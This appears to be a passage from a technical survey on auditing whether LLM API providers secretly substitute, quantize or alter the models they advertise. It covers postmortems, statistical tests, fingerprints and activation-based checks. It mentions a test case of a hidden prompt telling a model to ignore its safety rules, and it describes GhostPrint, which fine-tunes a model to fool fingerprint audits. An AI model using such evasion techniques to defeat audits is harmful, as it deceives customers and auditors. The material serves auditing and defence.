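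A chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one text and marks who is speaking. Small mistakes in it can do far more damage than rounding. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on 4,000 requests. In many of them, the model was supposed to call a tool, such as a search function. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the published weights running on vLLM made only 218.

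vLLM had discarded a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template garbled. After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007).

Much of the remaining gap came from software that Moonshot runs around the model. Its service blocks any token that would call a tool the customer hasn't offered. It also rewrites the labels of earlier tool calls into the format the model uses. Neither step is in the published weights, so a vendor could load the right files and still sell a noticeably worse service than Moonshot's.

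Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives examples of the other settings. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

- It had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its own tests this made the model slightly less capable but much faster.
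- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for over an hour, so the model seemed forgetful.
- A new instruction in the hidden system prompt told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had undone all three by April 20. It says its API, which developers call directly, was not affected. During those weeks, a developer using the API and a Claude Code user could both have correctly said they were using Opus 4.6, but only the Claude Code user had a worse service.

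### Faults that looked like a cheaper model

Claude users reported worse answers in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs, but customers would also see worse answers if a provider switched to a smaller model at busy times.

The first bug, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing increased the share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it reached 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to return to it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

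The second was a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third involved rounding. Some parts of the TPU software used 16-bit precision and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024, and removing it in August exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, that method could drop the most probable token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

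A hash of the weights would not have revealed the two TPU bugs, because the weights were correct. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't catch the problems either, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic worked out the extent of the problem gradually. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved on September 9 and added on September 12 that one had also affected Claude Opus 3.

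Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm this, but its account gives specific dates, affected models and technical causes. Some of the symptoms also fit a bug better than a switch to a smaller model, which would not normally insert Thai characters into English text.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each outside vendor of Kimi K2 and checks whether the vendor's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own service. Perfect agreement would score 100%, but because sampling is random, Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% in repeated runs of K2-0905 and 76% in those of K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks for the two versions at 80% and 73%.

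In November 2025, two of the 12 outside vendors of K2-0905 scored below the pass mark, Groq (69.5%) and Nebius (50.6%). Two of the 11 vendors of K2 Thinking also scored below it, NovitaAI (72.2%) and Chutes (68.1%). Nebius's score is far too low to be chance, but NovitaAI's is within a point of the pass mark and means little by itself.

The verifier also counts how many tool calls have a valid format. Four of the K2-0905 vendors that passed the first test got only 72% or 73% here. Moonshot's results also list plain vLLM at 76% and plain SGLang at 73%, so the simplest explanation is that these vendors were running ordinary open-source software without Moonshot's extra filter, rather than serving a degraded model.

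Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also traces odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking to many innocent causes, with a significant share coming from people using the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces the right settings in reasoning mode. Moonshot has also replaced the verifier with a set of six tests, including a long mathematics test meant to catch quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers will run it often. Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it competes with the vendors it is judging, but it has published the tool and half of the original test requests for others to check.

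### Four possible definitions

The strictest definition of "the same model" would require two servers to produce output that is identical bit for bit. Qin and colleagues describe a version of this for a single service. If the weights, number formats, hardware and software are fixed, two requests with the same prompt and random state must give identical results at every position that both replies reach. This is too strict a test of whether two servers run the same model. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, which would count as three different models, and an ordinary server's output could fail to match its own earlier output when the server is busier. Identical bits also don't show that the output is right, because two servers with the same broken chat template could match exactly.

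A looser definition requires the same computation within a rounding tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues use a specification that includes the weights, the precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. A provider complies if its output differs from a trusted recalculation only by the kind of numerical noise seen on machines that follow the specification. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both computations used the same seed.

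This definition can accept a provider that skips work. Part of a model's computation compares each token with earlier ones, and many of these comparisons barely affect the result. Song found that a provider running Qwen3-4B could avoid 12–15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000, while keeping each step within rounding error, if it knew exactly which comparisons mattered least. The definition can also reject an honest provider, because proper speculative decoding may use its random numbers in a different order, so the same seed can produce different tokens from the same distribution.

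Zhou and colleagues' definition compares the distributions of replies, and it handles speculative decoding correctly. But a provider could run the real model once for a popular question, store the reply, and give it to everyone who asks. Each customer who asks once would still receive a reply drawn from the right distribution. Measuring the distribution on ordinary questions would also fail to reveal a modified model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

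Equal benchmark scores are the easiest standard to check and the weakest. On GSM8K, Xin and colleagues measured 93.7–94.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 94.6–94.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, with a margin of error of about ±1.3 points, so two models from different companies, one more than twice the size of the other, would count as the same on that test. One model can also look like two if testers use different sampling settings.

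For the customer in the running example, the same computation within a tolerance is the best fit because it covers the promised precision as well as the answers. A customer of a closed model can't repeat the computation and would have to rely on the distribution of replies. Benchmarks can still reveal that something has gone wrong, but they are poor evidence of the cause.

### What the provider would have to disclose

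The provider in the example could shorten the context, add a hidden instruction or lower the reasoning budget without breaking any part of its promise. To make "the same model" testable, it would need to publish the following:

- a hash of the weights it actually loads, and the number formats of the weights, the cache and the arithmetic
- the number of active experts, and any limit on how many tokens an expert can take
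- the tokenizer, the chat template and any hidden system prompt
- anything that edits the conversation or restricts the reply, such as Moonshot's filter for tool calls
- the context limit, and what the software removes when a conversation exceeds it
- the default sampling settings and reasoning budget
- the rule for accepting drafts in speculative decoding
- the type and number of GPUs, and the version and settings of the serving software
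- which definition of "the same" it accepts, with a numerical tolerance

The tolerance has to come from measurements on honest servers, and it depends on which servers are included. When Karvonen and colleagues included two types of GPU in the honest group for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the range of acceptable differences widened, which made it harder to detect that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. A provider that uses several kinds of hardware could publish a separate tolerance for each, or publish repeated runs of its own service, as Moonshot does.

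A company with a closed model won't publish all of this. Under Song's design, it would instead publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, hidden prompts, templates and sampling rule without revealing them. As with a logged hash, customers could tell that something had changed, but not what.

One endpoint can also use several configurations at once, as happened when Anthropic's routing sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Each reply should therefore carry an identifier for the configuration that produced it. With such identifiers, Claude users in August 2025 could have sorted their bad answers by configuration and perhaps noticed that many came from the same group of servers. The identifier must come from the server that ran the model, because a label added by the router could repeat the router's mistake.

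## Can a customer detect a substituted model from its outputs?

The customer in the running example can test the service without the provider's help. Because the weights are public, the customer can run a reference model at the promised precision, on rented GPUs or through a provider they trust. They send the same prompts to the reference model and the endpoint, with the same sampling settings, and compare the replies. Sampling makes individual replies differ even when the provider is honest, so the customer uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

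Such a test can raise a false alarm about an honest provider, or it can miss a substitution. Researchers usually allow false alarms in 5% of honest cases and then measure the test's power, the probability that it detects a substitution.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is large when replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source. The test needs a way to score how similar two replies are, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues lined up the two replies and counted the positions where they match. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two reference replies to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ two endpoint replies to the same prompt, and $k$ the number of matching positions. Then

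$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2\,E[k(y,z)],$$

where $E$ means the average over many pairs.

Suppose the prompt is "Today the sky is", and each source answers twice:

| Source | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | blue and clear | blue and bright |
| Endpoint | grey and dull | grey and cloudy |

The two reference replies match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint replies. Each reference reply matches each endpoint reply in only one position, the word "and". The statistic is therefore $2 + 2 - 2 \times 1 = 2$. If the endpoint had returned "blue and calm" and "blue and wide", every pair would have matched in two positions, and the statistic would have been 0.

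To find out whether 2 is unusually high, the customer shuffles the four replies into new pairs and recalculates. Four replies split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits both give −1. A result as high as 2 would therefore turn up by chance one time in three, which is no evidence of substitution, so the customer needs more replies.

Gao and colleagues had five open-weight models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, with replies of up to 50 tokens. They compared each model with altered copies, some quantized and some watermarked (steered toward certain words to make the text traceable). With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test's median power, or rate of detecting altered copies, was 77.4%. A version of the test that counted only identical replies as matches did worse, because long replies rarely match in full.

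Those comparisons used tokens, but many services return only text, and comparing text character by character is harder. A character-by-character test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It detected the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in place of the 8-billion one 75% of the time, and models from other companies every time.

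In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar in API fees. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies also seemed to vary less than they should have, so a sampling setting could explain part of the difference.

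These models are now long out of date, and the count says little about the same companies today. A pass also proved less than it might seem. Together AI was one of only two companies that disclosed changes affecting their output, in its case quantization, and all four of its endpoints passed. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

### One ordinary question at a time

Few real users send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider could detect repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once.

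1. The auditor sends a prompt to the endpoint and keeps the reply.
2. The auditor runs the same prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model, where the provider can't see it.
3. The auditor scores all 101 replies by how unexpected the reference model finds them. For each token, they look up its position in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, take the logarithm, and average over the reply.
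4. The auditor works out what share of the reference replies have a lower score than the endpoint's reply.

With $m$ reference replies scoring $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and an endpoint reply scoring $s$, that share is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{s_j < s\} + U \cdot \#\{s_j = s\}\Big),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over 100 prompts, about ten values of $r$ should fall between 0 and 0.1, about ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A model that more often picks tokens the original finds unlikely would produce too many values near 1. To measure how uneven the values are, Zhu and colleagues sort them and compare each one with the value it would have if all $n$ were evenly spaced. With 100 prompts, the evenly spaced values are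 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. If $d_i$ is the gap between the $i$-th sorted value and its evenly spaced counterpart, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is

$$\omega^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2 + \frac{1}{12n},$$

which grows as the sorted values move away from even spacing.

Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so a provider would have trouble telling the audit from normal traffic. Because a provider might substitute a model for only some requests, they measured power for every share of substituted requests from none to all and averaged the results. Both tests in the table used 100 endpoint replies.

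| Substitution | Average power, rank test | Average power, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 8-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit Mistral 7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The rank test is the better of the two against 4-bit copies and hidden prompts, but neither can reliably detect an 8-bit copy.

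The rank test also raises fewer false alarms than MMD over some harmless differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, MMD raised an alarm in every trial and the rank test in 19%. The service was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's alarm rate fell to 21%.

### A pessimistic verdict in 2025

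*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined which tests would still work against a provider trying to save money without getting caught. Most failed to detect 8-bit copies of the original model.

| Test | What Cai and colleagues tried it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognize a model's writing | 8-bit copies of four models | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
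| Asking the model who it is | 8-bit copies, and a hidden prompt giving a false identity | The model names its family at best, and the hidden prompt usually changes the answer |
| MMD | An 8-bit copy answering some or all requests | Under 20% power for smaller models; for larger ones, no better than chance when the copy answered a fifth of requests |
| Benchmarks | 8-bit copies of five models | Scores usually close to the original's |
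| Exact comparison at temperature 0 | Commercial services running two open models | No exact match on any of 100 prompts |
| Log probabilities | The same weights on different GPUs and software | Small differences without any substitution |

In earlier research, the same classifier setup distinguished between different models with about 98% accuracy, and between larger and smaller models of one family with about 80%. But an 8-bit copy's text is too similar to the original's for the classifiers to distinguish them reliably. Their benchmark scores are also close. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher, with 33.21% against 29.55%.

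A provider can make benchmarks even less useful by recognizing their questions and sending them to the model it advertises. It can also refuse to disclose the temperature it uses, so that customers can't rule out temperature as the cause of a low score.

Log probabilities looked more promising. If the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 80% and the service reports 74%, the customer has some evidence that the models differ, even though both chose "blue". Cai and colleagues considered this the strongest software-only test and thought it sensitive enough to detect quantization. But the same weights gave slightly different values on A100 and H100 GPUs and in different versions of the serving software, especially for some early tokens. Serving many customers at once could add more variation. A tester would have to distinguish this noise from the effect of quantization. The paper shows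 the noise in sample replies but doesn't measure how often such a test would be wrong.

The customer also depends on the provider for the log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius returned none, and OpenAI returned them for at most 20 tokens at each step. A provider could stop returning them at any time, or return genuine ones only when it suspected an audit.

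Cai and colleagues therefore turned to TEEs, where hardware reports what the machine loaded and the provider can't behave differently for auditors. They ran Llama 3 8B on an H100 with and without a TEE, which reduced throughput by 15% with a single request but only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests. They saw persuading providers to adopt TEEs as the main obstacle, and a customer can't do that alone.

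### Asking for a random number

Two papers from July 2026 exploit the well-known tendency of language models to be bad at choosing randomly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner of the Prague University of Economics and Business asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, Llama 3.3 favored 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 37, 42 or 57.

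Bruckner used ten such tasks, including colors, animals, cities and coin flips, in four languages, for a total of 40 questions. Most models answered each question 30 times. A model's fingerprint is the set of its 40 answer distributions. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner averaged a distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, and answers from different models 0.463 apart. The study covered 165 models on OpenRouter and cost $34.44.

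An auditor has to choose how large a distance counts as suspicious. A low threshold causes false alarms and a high one causes misses. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both are equally common. It falls as the auditor asks more questions:

| Questions | Queries, at 15 per question | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
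| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An error rate of 7.3% is impressive for answers one token long, but it is too high to prove that a particular endpoint substituted a model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substituted model. The test would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 72 of the others. It makes more sense as a cheap way to choose which endpoints to examine more closely. The trials compared different models, so the error rate doesn't apply to detecting quantized copies of the same model.

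*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that also covers providers who substitute a model for only some requests. It asks for random output, such as a number from a range or a string of eight digits. A program turns each answer into 179 measurements, such as how often each symbol appears and how many times in a row it repeats, and estimates the probability that the reference model wrote the answer.

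In IRIS, the auditor first collects answers from the reference model and from likely substitutes, then uses them to calculate how many queries the audit will need. The auditor fixes that number before contacting the suspect endpoint. This is useful because an auditor who keeps querying until something looks wrong will eventually accuse an honest provider.

To detect partial substitution, IRIS counts "tells", which are answers that the reference model would rarely give. Suppose the provider sends a share $\epsilon$ of requests to the substitute, and a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells. To have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of seeing one, the auditor needs

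$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\, q}$$

queries, rounded up. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute and half its answers are tells, 60 queries give a 95% chance. Halving the share doubles the number of queries. If the two models give similar answers, however, tells are no longer rare in the reference model, and the number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the share quadruples it.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter to imitate a dishonest router. For a typical pair of models, these numbers of queries were enough to rank the mixed service as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time:

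| Share of requests substituted | Queries |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 40% | 8 |

Detection is also harder in a real audit because the auditor has to fix a threshold in advance. With 80 queries and 30% of requests substituted, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and flagged 1.7% of honest services. For previously seen substitutes, it could also estimate the share of substituted requests to within about four percentage points. For unseen substitutes, its detection rate fell only to 78%.

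The 85% figure covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the answers were too hard to tell apart, and many of these pairs were close relatives, such as two versions of Qwen3. A provider that secretly substitutes a model to save money might well choose a smaller relative of the advertised one, so the average probably overstates how well IRIS would detect a careful substitution. Related models can sometimes be told apart, though, since IRIS did very well on six sizes of Qwen3 running on the researchers' own machines.

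In that comparison, IRIS also beat the rank test by a wide margin when a fifth of requests went to another size of Qwen3. But both methods used IRIS's random strings, while Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test for ordinary questions.

### How much of the pessimism survives

Cai and colleagues found that MMD failed to detect substitution when an 8-bit copy of the same model answered a fifth of requests. IRIS can often detect substitution at that rate with a few dozen queries, but it was tested on substitution by a different model. The 2026 results therefore overturn the pessimism about detecting partial substitution only when the substitute is a distinct model. The rank test failed to detect 8-bit copies even with natural prompts and a full copy of the weights.

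If the provider in the running example replaced its 70-billion-weight model with one from another company, the customer would very probably find out. The customer would also have a good chance of detecting a 4-bit copy that answered every request. An 8-bit copy that answered a fifth of requests would probably go undetected by any test based only on text. Its answers might be almost as good, but the provider would still be breaking its promise of 16-bit precision and saving half the memory on those requests.

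More sensitive tests can also flag harmless differences between providers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers serving the same open model on OpenRouter and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to differences in quantization and GPU kernels. A customer would object to secret quantization but not to a different kernel, and the customer can't tell from the test result alone which one caused the difference. Bruckner's fingerprints were also less accurate when the reference came from a different provider. The chance of ranking a genuine endpoint as closer to the reference than an impostor fell from 97% to 88%.

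### Providers that recognize or imitate

Bruckner distinguishes providers that ignore audits from those that filter or imitate. A filtering provider recognizes test prompts and sends them to the real model. To prevent this, Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for every audit, since there are endless ways to ask for a random color. That should work if a model's favorite answers stay the same when the question is reworded, but Bruckner left testing this to future work. Even with rewording, an auditor who asks for eight random digits 80 times in a row will stand out unless they spread the requests over time and mix them with other traffic.

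The rank test has an advantage here because its prompts are real users' questions. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test it against a provider that knows exactly how the test works. Such a provider could predict which prompts would reveal the cheaper model and send only those to the real one.

An imitating provider trains the cheaper model to answer like the expensive one. Bruckner argues that this would be self-defeating, because a model that matched the original on every everyday prompt would practically be the original. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) weakens this argument, because the provider only has to match the original on the kinds of question that auditors ask. The paper's method, GhostPrint, fine-tunes a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks. It fooled four of these checks across three families of models without making the weaker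 model less useful. Its developers have not tried it on models as large as Qwen3 32B, so we don't yet know whether it would work with today's best models. But publishing a short list of test questions clearly makes imitation easier, and ordinary questions on any subject should be much harder to prepare for.

### Closed models and their resellers

The rank test needs the weights, so a customer can't use it on a closed model. MMD and both random-answer tests need only replies from a source the customer trusts. A customer testing a reseller of GPT-5 can use OpenAI's own service as that source.

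Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in their audit of shadow APIs, using LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match among a set of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the check, and another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it. At one service, the endpoint labeled GPT-4o-mini looked like the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. At two services, the endpoint labeled as DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

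To check how reliable these results were, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three that substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. For MMD, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. Eleven failures out of 24 is far more than false alarms at these rates would produce. MMD also found a difference in 40 of its 66 comparisons with the official services.

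LLMmap is less reliable at identifying the substitute than at detecting a mismatch. It identified two services' GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that small should have done far worse, so LLMmap probably picked the nearest model on its list when the services were running a different one. In another case, a service charging about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to be serving the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is an unlikely substitution for a service trying to cut costs.

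The worst drop in quality came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its score on medical questions fell by more than half. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced. Choosing a more expensive reseller wouldn't have helped, since price did not predict accuracy.

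Resellers and routers can also shorten the text that the model sees or charge for tokens it never processed. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) presents GateScope, a tool for auditing such behavior. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that it detected silent downgrades, switched models and billing errors at live services.

Bruckner found similar oddities on OpenRouter, an established router rather than a shadow API. Of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, not much less than the usual distance between different models. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples of one model usually are. Bruckner stresses that these findings are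 statistical and that each could have an innocent explanation.

### When the developer is the suspect

A customer who doubts OpenAI itself has no more trustworthy copy of GPT-5 to compare with, so they can only compare the service with its own past. They could save answers every week and use MMD to check whether this week's differ from last month's. A change might come from a smaller model, a routine update or a bug, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. The test would also show no change if OpenAI had served a smaller model from the first day.

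Fingerprints may also drift for ordinary reasons, and Bruckner did not measure how stable they are over several months. The study excluded models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answer follows hidden text and may behave differently. It therefore provides little evidence about some of the models that customers would most like to check.

In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed SUMMARK, a method for developers willing to cooperate with an auditor. Many services hide a model's reasoning but show a short summary of it. SUMMARK watermarks that summary and leaves the answer unchanged.

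The auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the secret words in a published summary and calculates

$$Z = \frac{C - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $C$ is the count, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the usual spread for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine 100-token summaries contain 40 of the secret words on average, with a spread of 5. A summary with only 25 would score −3, which would be strong evidence that it did not come from the claimed model and its add-on.

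SUMMARK reliably detected substitutes of a different family or size and rarely raised false alarms. The signal weakened when another model rewrote the summary, and SUMMARK's resistance to forgery also had limits. The auditor needs trusted access to each model beforehand, and the provider must be able to run the add-on but not to copy it or learn the secret words.

Even a perfect watermark would cover only the summary, so a provider could have a cheap model write the answer and the claimed model write the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that ruling this out would require tying the answer to the summary, or attesting the machine that produced both.

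## Can an auditor check a reply by recomputing it?

A test based only on text needs many replies, but an auditor who holds the weights can learn more from each one. In the running example, the customer could give the reference model the prompt followed by the provider's reply, and check the probability the model assigns to each token of the reply. If many tokens are very unlikely, a different model probably generated them.

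Checking a reply by recomputing it takes less computing time than generating it again. A model writes one token at a time, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the weights, one after another. The auditor already has all 500 tokens and can process them together in a single pass, called prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model partly on computers its developers did not control, gives a speedup of up to 100 times.

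If the auditor regenerates the reply and checks for an exact match, honest servers often fail because of rounding differences. With prefill, the auditor's model follows the provider's text even where it would have chosen another word, so the two calculations stay comparable. They still differ slightly, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

### A fingerprint of the calculation

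For every token, a model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Saving the last layer's activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes. *TOPLOC* reduces this to 258 bytes, or about eight bytes per token:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the last layer and notes their positions.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, with the position as $x$ and the activation as $y$.
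3. It saves the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and two more bytes for a number that shortens the positions.
4. The auditor runs the prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model, finds its 128 largest activations, and puts their positions into the polynomial.
5. The auditor compares the results with the trusted copy's activations and rejects the reply if they differ too much.

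The polynomial saves space because the provider doesn't have to list the positions. The points (2, 7) and (5, 13) take four numbers to store, but the line through them, $y = 2x + 3$, takes only two. If the auditor's largest activations are also 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5, the line gives those values. If a different model has a large activation at position 6, its value is unlikely to match the 15 that the line gives there.

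TOPLOC set its tolerance limits by experiment. It measured how much results differed between honest machines with different GPUs and software, and how much they differed when the model, prompt or number format was changed. It then placed the limits between the two ranges.

These limits are poor at detecting 8-bit formats, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to using one threshold for every model. Classifiers they trained on TOPLOC's fingerprints could detect an 8-bit cache almost perfectly on matching hardware, using less than one byte per token, so the fingerprints did hold enough information.

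The paper's own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, is even smaller. The provider and auditor use a shared random matrix to compress each token's activations into a few numbers, then measure the distance between their results. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. The hardest case was detecting an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the provider and auditor used different GPUs. To reach the same accuracy in that case, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

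Neither fingerprint shows that the advertised model wrote the reply. A provider could write it with a small model, then run the text once through the large model to get a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of cheating, since the provider still has to run the large model. But they also estimate that this single pass, called prefill, is three to five times faster than writing the reply. If using the small model cost a tenth as much as writing the reply with the large one, and prefill cost a quarter as much, the provider would still save 65%.

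### Sharing the random seed

Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of tokens as well. Software gets its "random" numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. In a common way of sampling, the model gives each possible token a raw score $\ell_i$, the software adds a random number $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and the token with the highest total wins:

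$$z_i = \ell_i + T \cdot g_i.$$

The auditor calculates the same totals from a trusted copy of the model and the same seed. The score for each token is the gap between the auditor's highest total and the total of the token that the provider returned. Suppose the text so far is "Today the sky is" and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total | Token-DiFR score if the provider returned it |
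|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| blue | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| grey | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Using the seed, the auditor expects "clear", although "blue" would look like the most natural reply without it. Rounding can swap two tokens with nearly equal totals, so an honest server produces many zeros and a few small scores, but a reply of "grey" would be much harder to explain.

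One token is still poor evidence, because a slightly altered model usually returns the same token as the original. The auditor caps the largest scores, so that no single outlier dominates, and then averages over many tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch from the altered server scores higher than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

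| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Karvonen and colleagues also report that Token-DiFR can detect 8-bit copies of a model within a few thousand tokens. The text-only tests mostly missed such copies.

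An auditor without the seed can measure how unlikely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. Detecting changes such as quantization this way takes five to ten times as many samples, and a provider can easily defeat the test. A 4-bit copy tends to produce slightly less likely tokens, but lowering its temperature makes them more likely again. After the researchers tuned the temperature to restore the average, this test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

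### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

At temperature 0 the software adds no random numbers, so an auditor doesn't need the seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B at this setting. They sent each service 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens from each, and compared the services' scores with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the model.

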